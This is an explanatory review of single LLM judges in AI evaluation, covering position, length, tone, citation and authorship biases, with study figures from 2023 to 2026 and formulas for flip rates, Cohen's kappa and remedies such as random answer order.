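# Single LLM judges in evaluation: how large their bias is and when one judge is good enough

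## How one model judges another, and what counts as bias

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), such as GPT or Claude, prompted to compare or grade the outputs of AI systems. Developers use LLM judges to decide which of two models writes better answers, whether a new version of a chatbot is good enough to release, or which answers belong in a training set. The practice spread because human readers are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics handle open-ended text less well than humans do. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, and Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *From Generation to Judgment* that these metrics perform poorly when many different answers could be good.

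### What the judge receives and returns

Li and colleagues write the process as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the answers being judged and R is the result. In pointwise judging (n = 1), the judge gives a single answer a score or a pass/fail verdict. In pairwise judging (n = 2), the judge compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. A judge can also rank a longer list, but most evaluations use one answer or two.

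*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses typical judging prompts. The pairwise prompt contains a user's question and two answers under the neutral headings "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The judge is told to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and finish with a fixed code for A, B or a tie, which a program reads. It is also told to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The pointwise prompt contains a single answer, which the judge is told to rate from 1 to 10.

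Judges differ in how much they write before the verdict, and this can matter a good deal. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, includes one judge that states only its preference and another that first writes its own answer to the question. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions in both orders, and with the default prompt it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem first cut this to 6. Having it solve the problem separately, then pasting that solution into the prompt as a reference, cut it to 3.

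A single verdict is weak evidence about a candidate, the system being judged, so evaluators collect many. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes the Arena-Hard benchmark, in which a judge compares a candidate's answers to 500 difficult prompts with fixed answers from a version of GPT-4. The candidate's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. With 270 wins, 200 losses and 30 ties, for example, the win rate is 57.0% if each tie counts as half a win and 57.4% if the evaluator drops the ties. Evaluators summarize pointwise verdicts as a pass rate, the share of answers that pass, or as an average score.

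Pairwise judging of every candidate against every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per prompt, which is 15 for six candidates and 190 for twenty. Pointwise judging of twenty candidates takes only twenty gradings, but Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes. The practitioners' guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* recommends pointwise judging for properties that an answer has or lacks on its own, such as faithfulness to a source text, and pairwise judging for subjective ones, such as tone or persuasiveness.

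### One pair of answers, four tests

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can be frozen. Candidate X says yes, provided the rice cools quickly and the user reheats it until it steams. Candidate Y also says yes, but leaves out the cooling. The judge receives X's answer labelled A and Y's labelled B, and returns "A". Four small experiments show how much that verdict depends on the content of the answers.

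The evaluator can swap the order so that Y's answer comes first. A judge that responds only to content now returns "B", the new letter of X's answer. If it returns "A" again, it now prefers Y's answer, and the pair counts as a swap flip. The swap flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's preferred answer changes after the swap.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports how far the first position's win rate is from one half. This shows whether one position gains overall, which the swap flip rate does not. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, with 12 swap flips and no ties. If the first position wins both times in all 12 flipped pairs, it wins 112 of the 200 verdicts, or 56%. If each position wins both times in six of them, each wins half of the verdicts. The flip rate is 12% in both cases, but only the first suggests a general preference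 for one position.

The evaluator can also pad one answer, say by giving Y's advice twice in different words. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, point out that a judge that rewards padding errs only when the worse answer is padded, and a judge that punishes padding errs only when the better one is. A test that pads only worse answers will therefore make a judge that punishes padding look robust. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) adds the same innocuous text every time, which is easy to control. Lukassen and colleagues instead use padding that GPT-4-Turbo wrote for each answer, which reads more naturally but may change more than the length.

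Two kinds of experiment can test whether a judge's verdict depends on who wrote an answer. The first changes only the label, replacing "Assistant A" in the prompt with the name of a famous model and leaving the text alone. The second tests the effect of actual authorship, which can matter even without a label because a judge may favour text that resembles its own. Self-preference means that a judge favours its own answers more than their quality warrants, and family preference means that it favours answers from models of the same developer or model line. Both are harder to test than the effect of answer order, because evaluators can't change who wrote an answer while keeping its words the same, and rewriting it in the judge's style may also change its quality. Evaluators therefore need an outside measure of quality, such as human verdicts or known correct answers.

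Finally, the evaluator can send the identical prompt again. Most LLMs choose their words partly at random, so the judge may pick X the first time and Y the second. Norman and colleagues set this randomness to its minimum and still saw some verdicts change. Studies count such repeat flips in two ways. Lukassen and colleagues send each prompt twice and count how often the verdicts differ, while Norman and colleagues run each prompt three to five times and also report how often single runs match the majority verdict. The two measures can give different numbers for the same judge. If a judge picks X on 90% of runs and Y on 10%, a single run differs from the usual verdict 10% of the time, but two runs differ from each other 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

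### Separating bias from noise

A judge is biased when something that should not matter, such as answer order, padding or authorship, systematically shifts its verdicts. Noise is a change of verdict when the same judge sees identical input again. The raw rate at which verdicts flip after two answers swap places includes both bias and noise, since some of the pairs would have flipped without the swap.

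Lukassen and colleagues separate them with a subtraction. Let RR, the robustness rate, be the share of verdicts that stay the same after an irrelevant change, and CR, the consistency rate, the share that stay the same when the prompt is simply repeated. The excess is then

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR.

If swapping the answers flips 12 of 100 verdicts and repeating the prompt flips 5, the excess is 7 flips in 100. For a noisy judge, the excess slightly understates the bias, because a random change can cancel one caused by the cue. Subtracting the flips seen on repetition can reverse a comparison between judges. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text and hardly ever change a verdict on repetition. The typical typed model looked more robust than the typical 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests when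 compared by the raw robustness rate, but in only three when compared by excess flips.

An excess may be too small to matter. Lukassen and colleagues therefore count a bias only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for E is above 0.05, which means at least five wrong reactions per 100 prompts beyond chance. Whether a judge counts as having a given bias thus depends partly on the choice of margin. They describe their margin as a judgment call and repeat the count with margins of 0.02 and 0.10.

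None of these rates measures whether the verdicts are right. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) states this limit explicitly. It compares each judge's verdicts with the same judge's verdicts on clean text, which measures stability rather than correctness. A judge that preferred Y's incomplete advice in all four tests would have no flips. Consistency across repeated runs is even weaker evidence of correctness because, as Norman and colleagues observe, a judge that always picks the first answer agrees perfectly with itself. To find out whether verdicts are right, evaluators have to compare them with something outside the judge, usually human judgments.

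### GPT-4 and human voters in 2023

Zheng and colleagues established the method with a large comparison of GPT-4's judgments and people's. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from writing to maths, and collected answers from six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. GPT-4 judged all the pairs of answers, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on them. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter in 85% of cases, while two human voters agreed with each other in 81%. In a second dataset of 3,000 votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people in 87% of cases.

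These percentages exclude ties, and the study counted a pair as a tie if GPT-4 contradicted itself when the order of the answers was swapped. Excluding ties removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time on the first turn, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random voting would give 33%. On the second turn, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly less often than people agreed with each other, 66% compared with 67%.

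The 81% agreement between people may be a low estimate, so GPT-4's 85% agreement with people does not mean that it judged better than a person. The study's appendix explains this with an example in which three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that chooses A agrees with two of the three people. The appendix also gives a stricter benchmark, the agreement between a single voter and the majority of voters, which was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 fell short of both figures. Its agreement with people rose from about 70% when the models being compared were similar in quality to nearly 100% when they were very unequal.

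The same study named three biases that researchers still test for. Position bias was large in the models of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. To test for verbosity bias, the preference for longer answers, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. The evidence for self-preference, which they called "self-enhancement bias", was weaker. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data could not settle whether the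 bias existed.

All of these figures describe models from 2023. Some of the biases are much smaller in 2026 judges, and at least one has reversed direction.

### Why 85% agreement can mean much less

Two raters agree some of the time even if neither looks at the answers. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Take an invented case in which a judge and a group of people each pass or fail 100 answers:

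| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The judge and the people agree on 85 of the 100 answers (80 passes and 5 fails), so pₒ = 0.85. By chance, both would pass an answer with probability 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 and both would fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, so pₑ = 0.78. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32. The judge failed only 5 of the 15 answers that people failed. A judge that passed everything would also reach 85% agreement, but its kappa would be 0.

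Kappa values are hard to compare between datasets with different mixes of verdicts. If both raters had passed half of the answers, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Kappa also depends on how "chance" is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, lists several definitions. If chance means that each rater tosses a fair coin, the table above also yields 0.70. Common labels, such as "moderate" for values between 0.41 and 0.60, are conventions.

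Norman and colleagues computed both measures for 21 judges on MT-Bench in spring 2026. Raw agreement with people was between 79% and 85%, and kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. Chance agreement cannot account for most of this gap, although they attribute the gap to it. With three equally common verdicts, pₑ is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa includes them. At that level of chance, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. Much of the disagreement left out of the raw figure is therefore over which answers are about equally good.

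### What makes a decision low-stakes

How much a judge's errors matter depends on what people do with the verdicts. A low-stakes decision is one that costs little if it is wrong, and that people can notice and reverse cheaply. The parts of this definition fit together in a simple expression for the expected loss:

expected loss = p × [q × (d + r) + (1 − q) × D]

Here p is the probability that the decision is wrong, and q is the probability that someone notices the error. If someone notices, the loss is the damage up to that point, d, plus the loss from reversing the decision, r. If nobody notices, the loss is the full damage, D. The judge affects only p. "Stakes" refers to everything inside the square brackets, which depends on the decision.

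The stakes are low when a team uses a judge to choose between two prompts for summarising its own meetings. The team reads the summaries every day, would probably notice a decline, and can restore the old prompt in minutes. The stakes are higher when the judge selects answers for training a model. Each wrong verdict does little harm, but hardly anyone reads the selected answers one by one, and undoing the damage may mean training the model again. The harm from a single wrong verdict is therefore a poor guide to the stakes when one decision, such as adopting a filter, commits a team to thousands of verdicts that nobody will check. With a chatbot that gives medical advice, D can be so large that even a small chance of missing an error matters a lot.

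## Position bias: verdicts that change when the answers swap places

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. It is the easiest judge bias to test, because swapping the two answers leaves their wording unchanged. The swap doesn't affect which answer is better, so a judge that picks a different winner afterwards was wrong at least once. Evaluators can find these errors without human labels, although the swap does not show which verdict was wrong.

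### Two statistics from the same test

Leave ties aside for the moment. Let f₁ be the share of pairs on which the first position wins in both orders, and f₂ the share on which the second position does. Then

swap flip rate = f₁ + f₂

P(first answer wins) − 0.5 = (f₁ − f₂) / 2

Opposite flips can cancel in the second statistic in practice too, as they did in the earlier example of 12 flipped pairs. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare short summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, showing each pair in both orders. With the summaries placed before the article, GPT-OSS-120b chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 11.3% of pairs, and whichever came second on 12.3%. Its verdict flipped on almost a quarter of pairs, yet the summary in first position won 49.5% of the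 time. With the article placed first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52.3% of pairs, and whichever came second on only 1.0%. The summary in first position won 75.6% of its verdicts.

Many researchers report the second statistic as a distance, |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|, which doesn't show which position the judge favors. This statistic matters most when an evaluator always shows one candidate first, because that candidate then gets the whole advantage. The flip rate matters whenever someone relies on single verdicts.

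### Twenty-one judges in spring 2026

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. They measured position bias on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, as the distance between the first answer's win rate and one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. A value of 0.192 means that the first answer won either 69% or 31% of the time. Thirteen of the 21 judges had a bias of 0.05 or less.

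They also measured flip rates for 17 of the judges on MT-Bench and on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, each of which has one objectively correct answer. The median judge changed its verdict on about 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and about 17% on JudgeBench. The table gives their figures for ten judges.

| Judge | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Single runs that match the majority verdict (MT-Bench) | Swap flip rate (MT-Bench) | Swap flip rate (JudgeBench) |
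|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 98.9% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 97.9% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 97.2% | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 97.2% | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 96.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 99.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 96.1% | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 97.5% | 12.7% | 38.0% |
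| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 94.3% | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 99.5% | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The bias figures and the flip rates come from separate runs and should not be converted into one another. For nine of the 17 judges, the bias is larger than half the flip rate, which would be impossible if both came from the same verdicts and a tie counted as half a win. The reason may be how ties were counted. If a tie counts as a loss for the first answer, a judge that calls many ties gets a high bias figure even when it treats both positions alike. The flip rates are therefore the safer guide.

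Flip rates still include noise. Minimax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B flipped about equally often on MT-Bench, but 5.7% of Minimax's runs departed from its own majority verdict, which implies that two runs in the same order differed about 11% of the time. Only about 7 of its 18 flips per 100 are therefore in excess of that noise. Qwen hardly ever changed its verdict when a run was repeated in the same order, so nearly all of its flips come from swapping the answers.

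On JudgeBench, less accurate judges tended to flip more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed best with the correct answers and flipped least, while GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest kappas of the 17 judges and flipped most. Part of the link is arithmetic, since a verdict that flips is wrong in one of the two orders. The pattern is also consistent with judges falling back on position when they cannot work out which answer is right.

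### Steady judges that favour one position

Norman and colleagues use the term "consistency–bias paradox" for judges that give nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs but still favour answers in one position. They apply it to judges with a test–retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 means that repeated runs always agree, and a position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B (reliability 0.992, bias 0.192) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988, 0.125) meet both thresholds.

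Repeating a prompt doesn't expose position bias, because the answers stay in the same order and the judge's preference for a position repeats too. A repeatable judge is not necessarily biased, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the third-highest reliability of the 17 judges and the lowest flip rate on both benchmarks. The danger is that a team that validates judges only by rerunning them would have ranked Qwen 3 8B first. Norman and colleagues advise checking any judge with a reliability above 0.95 for position bias before calling it reliable.

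The judges behind these figures mostly did not reason before answering, because Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning where the models allowed it, to keep the judges comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a small reasoning budget of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.002, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no reasoning budget, may therefore reflect reasoning as well as size. Norman and colleagues had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all stay below 0.05 because they are reasoning models, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Since reasoning was off or nearly off, evaluators can learn little from that result about how reasoning affects position bias.

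### The first measurements

Position bias was far larger in 2023, when most of the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested favoured the first answer. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared answers to 80 questions from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a small open model. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. Swapping the order changed ChatGPT's verdict on 66 of the 80 questions and GPT-4's on 37, though GPT-4 favoured the first answer. The prompt had told both judges not to let the order affect their judgment.

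The same study found that the bias depends on which models are being compared. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a clearly weaker model, swapping the answers changed its verdict on only 4 of 80 questions. When ChatGPT judged the same pair, its verdict still changed on 42.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, extended the test to 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations, on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. On MT-Bench, the judges kept their verdict after a swap on 57% to 82% of pairs, with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the top and Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro at the bottom. Repeating the prompts three times showed that chance could not explain the flips of the more capable judges. The direction of the bias was less stable than its size, with GPT-4 leaning slightly towards the second answer on MT-Bench and the first on DevBench.

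Shi and colleagues also found that the flip rate depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers and hardly at all on their length. Their measure of quality is partly circular, because they inferred it from each candidate's win rate in the same verdicts and counted reversed pairs as ties. Frequent flips therefore pull a candidate's win rate towards one half and make the candidate look close in quality to its opponent. Wang and colleagues' comparison of Vicuna with a stronger and a weaker opponent also supports the link between quality difference and flip rate, without this circularity.

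### Why recent results differ so much

Studies published in 2026 report anything from almost no position effect to a change of winner in more than half of all pairs. The age of the judge explains some of the difference. Lukassen and colleagues tested seven judges on the same pairs and found at most 6 excess flips per 100 pairs in the five judges from 2026, against 37 and 21 in the two older ones. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that 55.4% of pairs changed winner in a test of older open models. But newer models are not always more consistent. In Norman and colleagues' test on MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 flipped more often than GPT-4.1, 11.4% against 7.8%. Size also matters, at least in tasks other than judging. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models with fewer than 32 billion parameters generally show more severe position bias in every language tested.

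A judge's position bias on one task is also a poor predictor of its bias on another. GPT-5.4 had the fourth-largest position bias among the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people rate advertising in chatbot answers, it was the only one of eight judges whose order effect was indistinguishable from zero in both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a moderate bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) finds that it strongly prefers the second answer when comparing summaries. Order affected its verdict on 908 pairs, and it chose the second summary both times on 794 of them and the first both times on one. On the same data, order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on 142 pairs, and that judge had almost no preference for either position.

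Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when little else separates two answers. They made their task deliberately hard. Four models summarized each article, and a program sent the summaries back for revision until each was about a tenth of the article's length. This removed most of the length differences that had previously decided many comparisons. The judges had to choose a winner, and the verdict flipped for 24% to 53% of pairs when the summaries swapped places, depending on the judge and the prompt.

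Their own check supports this only weakly. Pairs that flipped were barely more similar than pairs that did not, with average similarity scores of 0.876 and 0.868. But nearly all their pairs were close, and similar wording does not imply similar quality. Another result suggests that the verdicts that survived the swap reflect something stable. When a judge named the same winner in both orders for all three pairs among three summaries, its choices formed a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) in at most 1.7% of cases.

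In Zarei and colleagues' test, letting the judge call a tie reduced outright reversals in seven of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. But total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight, because judges often called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. For GPT-5-mini, with the article placed first, reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but another 26.4% of pairs were ties in one order only. Counting these as flips can therefore triple a study's flip rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never called a tie, but its disagreement still rose from 53% to 70% when the prompt offered one.

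Ties also change how often a judge's two verdicts would agree by chance. *mimeo* (2026) points out that evaluators cannot compare a judge's consistency with 50% once ties are possible. Suppose a judge ignores the answers, calls a tie 80% of the time and otherwise picks either position equally often. Its two verdicts will agree on 66% of pairs (0.8² for ties plus 2 × 0.1² for winners).

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the small model Qwen 3 4B with its reasoning mode off and on. With reasoning on, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places rose from 83.4% to 91.3%. The gain was largest for maths and coding questions, from 76.4% to 96.4%, and there was none for easy chat questions, where the judge was already at 95%. This again suggests that order matters most where the judge would otherwise have to guess.

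*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports contrary evidence. It measures how far a judge's graded preferences differ between the two orders. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning first made very large differences more common, even where the average difference shrank. Perhaps a judge that has argued for one answer becomes more certain of it, so when its two verdicts conflict, they conflict completely. The two results are compatible because the first counts flips, while the second gives most weight to the size of the largest ones.

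In seven of Zarei and colleagues' eight combinations, judges favoured the summary next to the article. Moving the article therefore reversed the bias for some judges. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came first, and the second when the article came last. Evaluators cannot correct for position bias by looking up a judge's preferred position, because that preference depends on their own prompt.

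### What random order repairs

The cheapest remedy is to decide at random, for each pair, which answer comes first. Suppose position alone decides a share r of the pairs, and candidate X wins a share w of the others. If the judge always favours the first position and X always stands first, X's measured win rate is (1 − r)w + r. If X always stands second, it is (1 − r)w. Random order gives X half of the pairs that position decides:

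measured win rate = (1 − r)w + r/2

If position decides 15% of pairs (r = 0.15) and X wins 60% of the rest (w = 60%), X wins 66% of comparisons when always first, 51% when always second, and 58.5% in random order. Random order removes the unfair advantage but shrinks X's lead over an even split from 10 points to 8.5, a factor of 1 − r. An evaluator then needs about 38% more pairs to detect the lead with the same confidence. If position decides half of the pairs, X's win rate in random order drops from 60% to 55%, and the evaluator needs four times as many pairs as without position bias.

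The formula may overstate the loss. Pairs that flip tend to be close, and if X deserves to win half of them, then r/2 is the right credit and random order loses nothing. Position may also influence a verdict without deciding it alone. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this case by adding a fixed push for position to the judge's preference, on top of the difference in quality. Let D be the first position's share of wins minus its share of losses when two answers are equally good. For answers of nearly equal quality, the judge's response to quality, averaged over both orders, is then multiplied by about 1 − D².

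A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 57.5% of the time has D = 0.15 and keeps about 98% of its sensitivity, compared with 85% under the simple formula. If it picks the first answer 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and it keeps only 36%. Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on prompts they had not used to estimate the position effects. Across 15 judges, the observed shrinkage was on average within about 3% of the predicted value. Mild position bias therefore affects an average win rate less than the flip rate suggests, but severe bias destroys most of the information. One judge in their data picked the first answer in more than 99% of verdicts, and no choice of order can recover a preference from its verdicts.

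To correct for position bias, Liu and colleagues record which answer came first and estimate the position effect together with the candidates' scores. On MT-Bench data, this moved GPT-4 above Claude-v1 into first place, which matched the human votes.

### Asking in both orders

An evaluator can also show the judge every pair twice, once in each order, and count X as the winner only if it wins both times. If pairs whose verdict flips count as ties, worth half a win each, the expected win rate is again (1 − r)w + r/2. The second order makes the estimate slightly more precise and shows which pairs flipped, but it doubles the number of judge calls and does not undo the dilution. With r = 0.15, w = 60% and a judge that otherwise repeats its verdicts exactly, the options compare as follows.

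| Design | Verdicts needed | Expected win rate | Standard error (points) | Shows which pairs flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, random order | 500 | 58.5% | 2.2 | no |
| 500 prompts, both orders | 1,000 | 58.5% | 2.0 | yes |
| 1,000 prompts, random order | 1,000 | 58.5% | 1.6 | no |

A team that wants a single average and has plenty of prompts does better to spend its money on new prompts than on judging the same ones in both orders. Judging in both orders makes more sense when the set of prompts is fixed, or when each verdict matters on its own, as in choosing answers for training. The extra cost can be small. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid, 500 verdicts from Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost about $3.64, and a second order would double that.

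The two verdicts on a pair, one for each answer order, are not independent evidence. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, therefore merges them into one outcome per pair and warns that counting them separately would double the apparent sample size. It also lists the pairs without a stable winner, because an average would hide that the judge could not resolve them.

Dropping the reversed pairs would bring X's measured win rate back to 60%, but only for the 85% of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. The omitted pairs are probably the closest ones. Counting them as ties keeps them in the result but loses any real difference between the two answers. This loss can be large. With a forced choice and the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the same winner in both orders on only 47% of Zarei and colleagues' pairs. Their best protocol, which had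 the judge analyse the summaries on each criterion before comparing them and also allowed ties, cut disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%. However, the judge named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and in most of the rest it called a tie both times. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell how many of those ties were correct.

Wang and colleagues did have human labels, and they compared the remedies using six verdicts per question for each. When GPT-4 gave all six with the answers in one randomly chosen order, it agreed with the human majority on 60.9% of the 80 questions. When it gave three in each order, agreement rose to 62.5%, a difference of about one question. With ChatGPT as the judge, agreement rose slightly more, from 55.6% to 58.7%.

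Disagreement was more useful as a warning that a verdict might be wrong. Wang and colleagues had people judge the 16 questions on which GPT-4's verdicts varied most across orders and repetitions, and agreement rose to 73.8%. The human verdicts also served as the reference, so these 16 automatically counted as correct. The rise still shows that they included 9 of GPT-4's 30 errors, an error rate of 56% compared with 38% overall.

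To save money, an evaluator can judge every pair once in random order, then repeat a random sample with the order swapped. With 500 pairs, repeating 100 adds 20% to the cost and estimates a flip rate of 15% to within about 7 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a judge like Claude Opus 4.6 from one that flips on a third of the pairs, and the estimate comes from the evaluator's own prompt and answers.

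## Length, formatting, tone and citations

A judge that prefers long or well-formatted answers may be choosing the better ones, because longer answers often contain more of what the reader needs, and lists or headings can make a technical answer easier to follow. To show a bias, an evaluator has to change an answer's style while keeping its content fixed, and then see whether the verdict changes. Unlike a test of answer order, this test has to change the text, which can itself make the answer worse. Padding can make a clear answer tedious, and an angry tone can make it rude.

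### How CALM changes the style of an answer

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CALM, a benchmark for twelve possible biases of LLM judges. Most of its tests compare a judge's verdicts on a pair of answers, one known to be better, before and after a single change.

To test the effects of length and tone, Ye and colleagues took maths and science questions with definite answers and had GPT-4-Turbo write two correct answers to each, one less clear and coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote one of them. To pad an answer, it added relevant but redundant sentences. To change the tone, it made the answer cheerful, sad, angry or fearful while keeping the length and the conclusion. One angry solution to a problem about car prices begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" To test the effect of citations, Ye and colleagues used questions from public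 preference datasets and added an invented book, web address or quotation to the end of an answer.

Ye and colleagues tested six LLM judges from 2024. The judges kept 88% to 98% of their verdicts when the researchers padded answers, but only 65% to 80% when the tone changed. In the tone test, the judges kept at least 97% of their verdicts when the original prompts were repeated, so noise explains little of the effect of tone. Noise matters more in the citation test, where GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts when a citation was added and 85.6% when the original prompts were repeated.

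CALM adds padding only to the worse answer, and its published examples also add citations to the worse answer, so these tests can't detect a judge that marks answers down for padding or citations.

### Seven judges under the same tests

Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of CALM's tests in October 2026 on two of its original judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on five judges from 2026. They also added padding and citations to the better answer, and showed the better answer first in only half of the pairs. They generated new citations because most of those in CALM's released file belonged to other questions. Each judge received 13,251 altered prompts once and 972 original prompts twice.

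The table shows excess flips per 100 prompts. Values in bold count as a bias under the study's margin of 5. The last row gives the cost of 1,000 judgments in US dollars.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding on the worse answer | **16** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
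| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | **19** | **14** | **13** | **10** | **17** |
| Emotional tone on either answer | **17** | **30** | **38** | **29** | **31** | **35** | **35** |
| Citation on the worse answer | **13** | **12** | **32** | **14** | 9 | 12 | **12** |
| Citation on the better answer | 7 | **14** | **29** | **31** | **35** | **29** | **26** |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | **15** | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
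| Famous model's name on the worse answer | **10** | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Cost per 1,000 judgments | $0.68 | $7.31 | $2.59 | $7.28 | $1.48 | $1.50 | $0.31 |

How much the excess understates a bias depends on how noisy the judge is. If a cue changes a share q of verdicts and chance acts independently of it, the measured excess is

E = q × (2CR − 1),

where CR is again the consistency rate. Claude Haiku 5.5 repeats about 91% of its verdicts on the questions used for citations, so its 12 excess flips correspond to a true effect of about 15. For judges that nearly always repeat themselves, the two figures are almost the same.

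Two of the cues now bias judges much less than they used to. Lukassen and colleagues tested majority claims by adding a sentence stating that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people preferred the worse answer. They tested model names by labelling the worse answer with a strong recent model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the better one with an old or weak model, such as Llama-2-7B. Both cues biased GPT-3.5 Turbo, but neither met the threshold in any judge from 2026. Small effects remain possible, since the interval for model names on Claude Haiku 5.5 runs from 3 to 10.

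Results for claimed majorities also depend on the test setup. GPT-4o kept 79% of its verdicts in Ye and colleagues' experiment and 92% in the newer one by Lukassen and colleagues. Ye and colleagues used a more random setting and 150 questions, while Lukassen and colleagues used 439 questions and always had the claimed majority back the worse answer.

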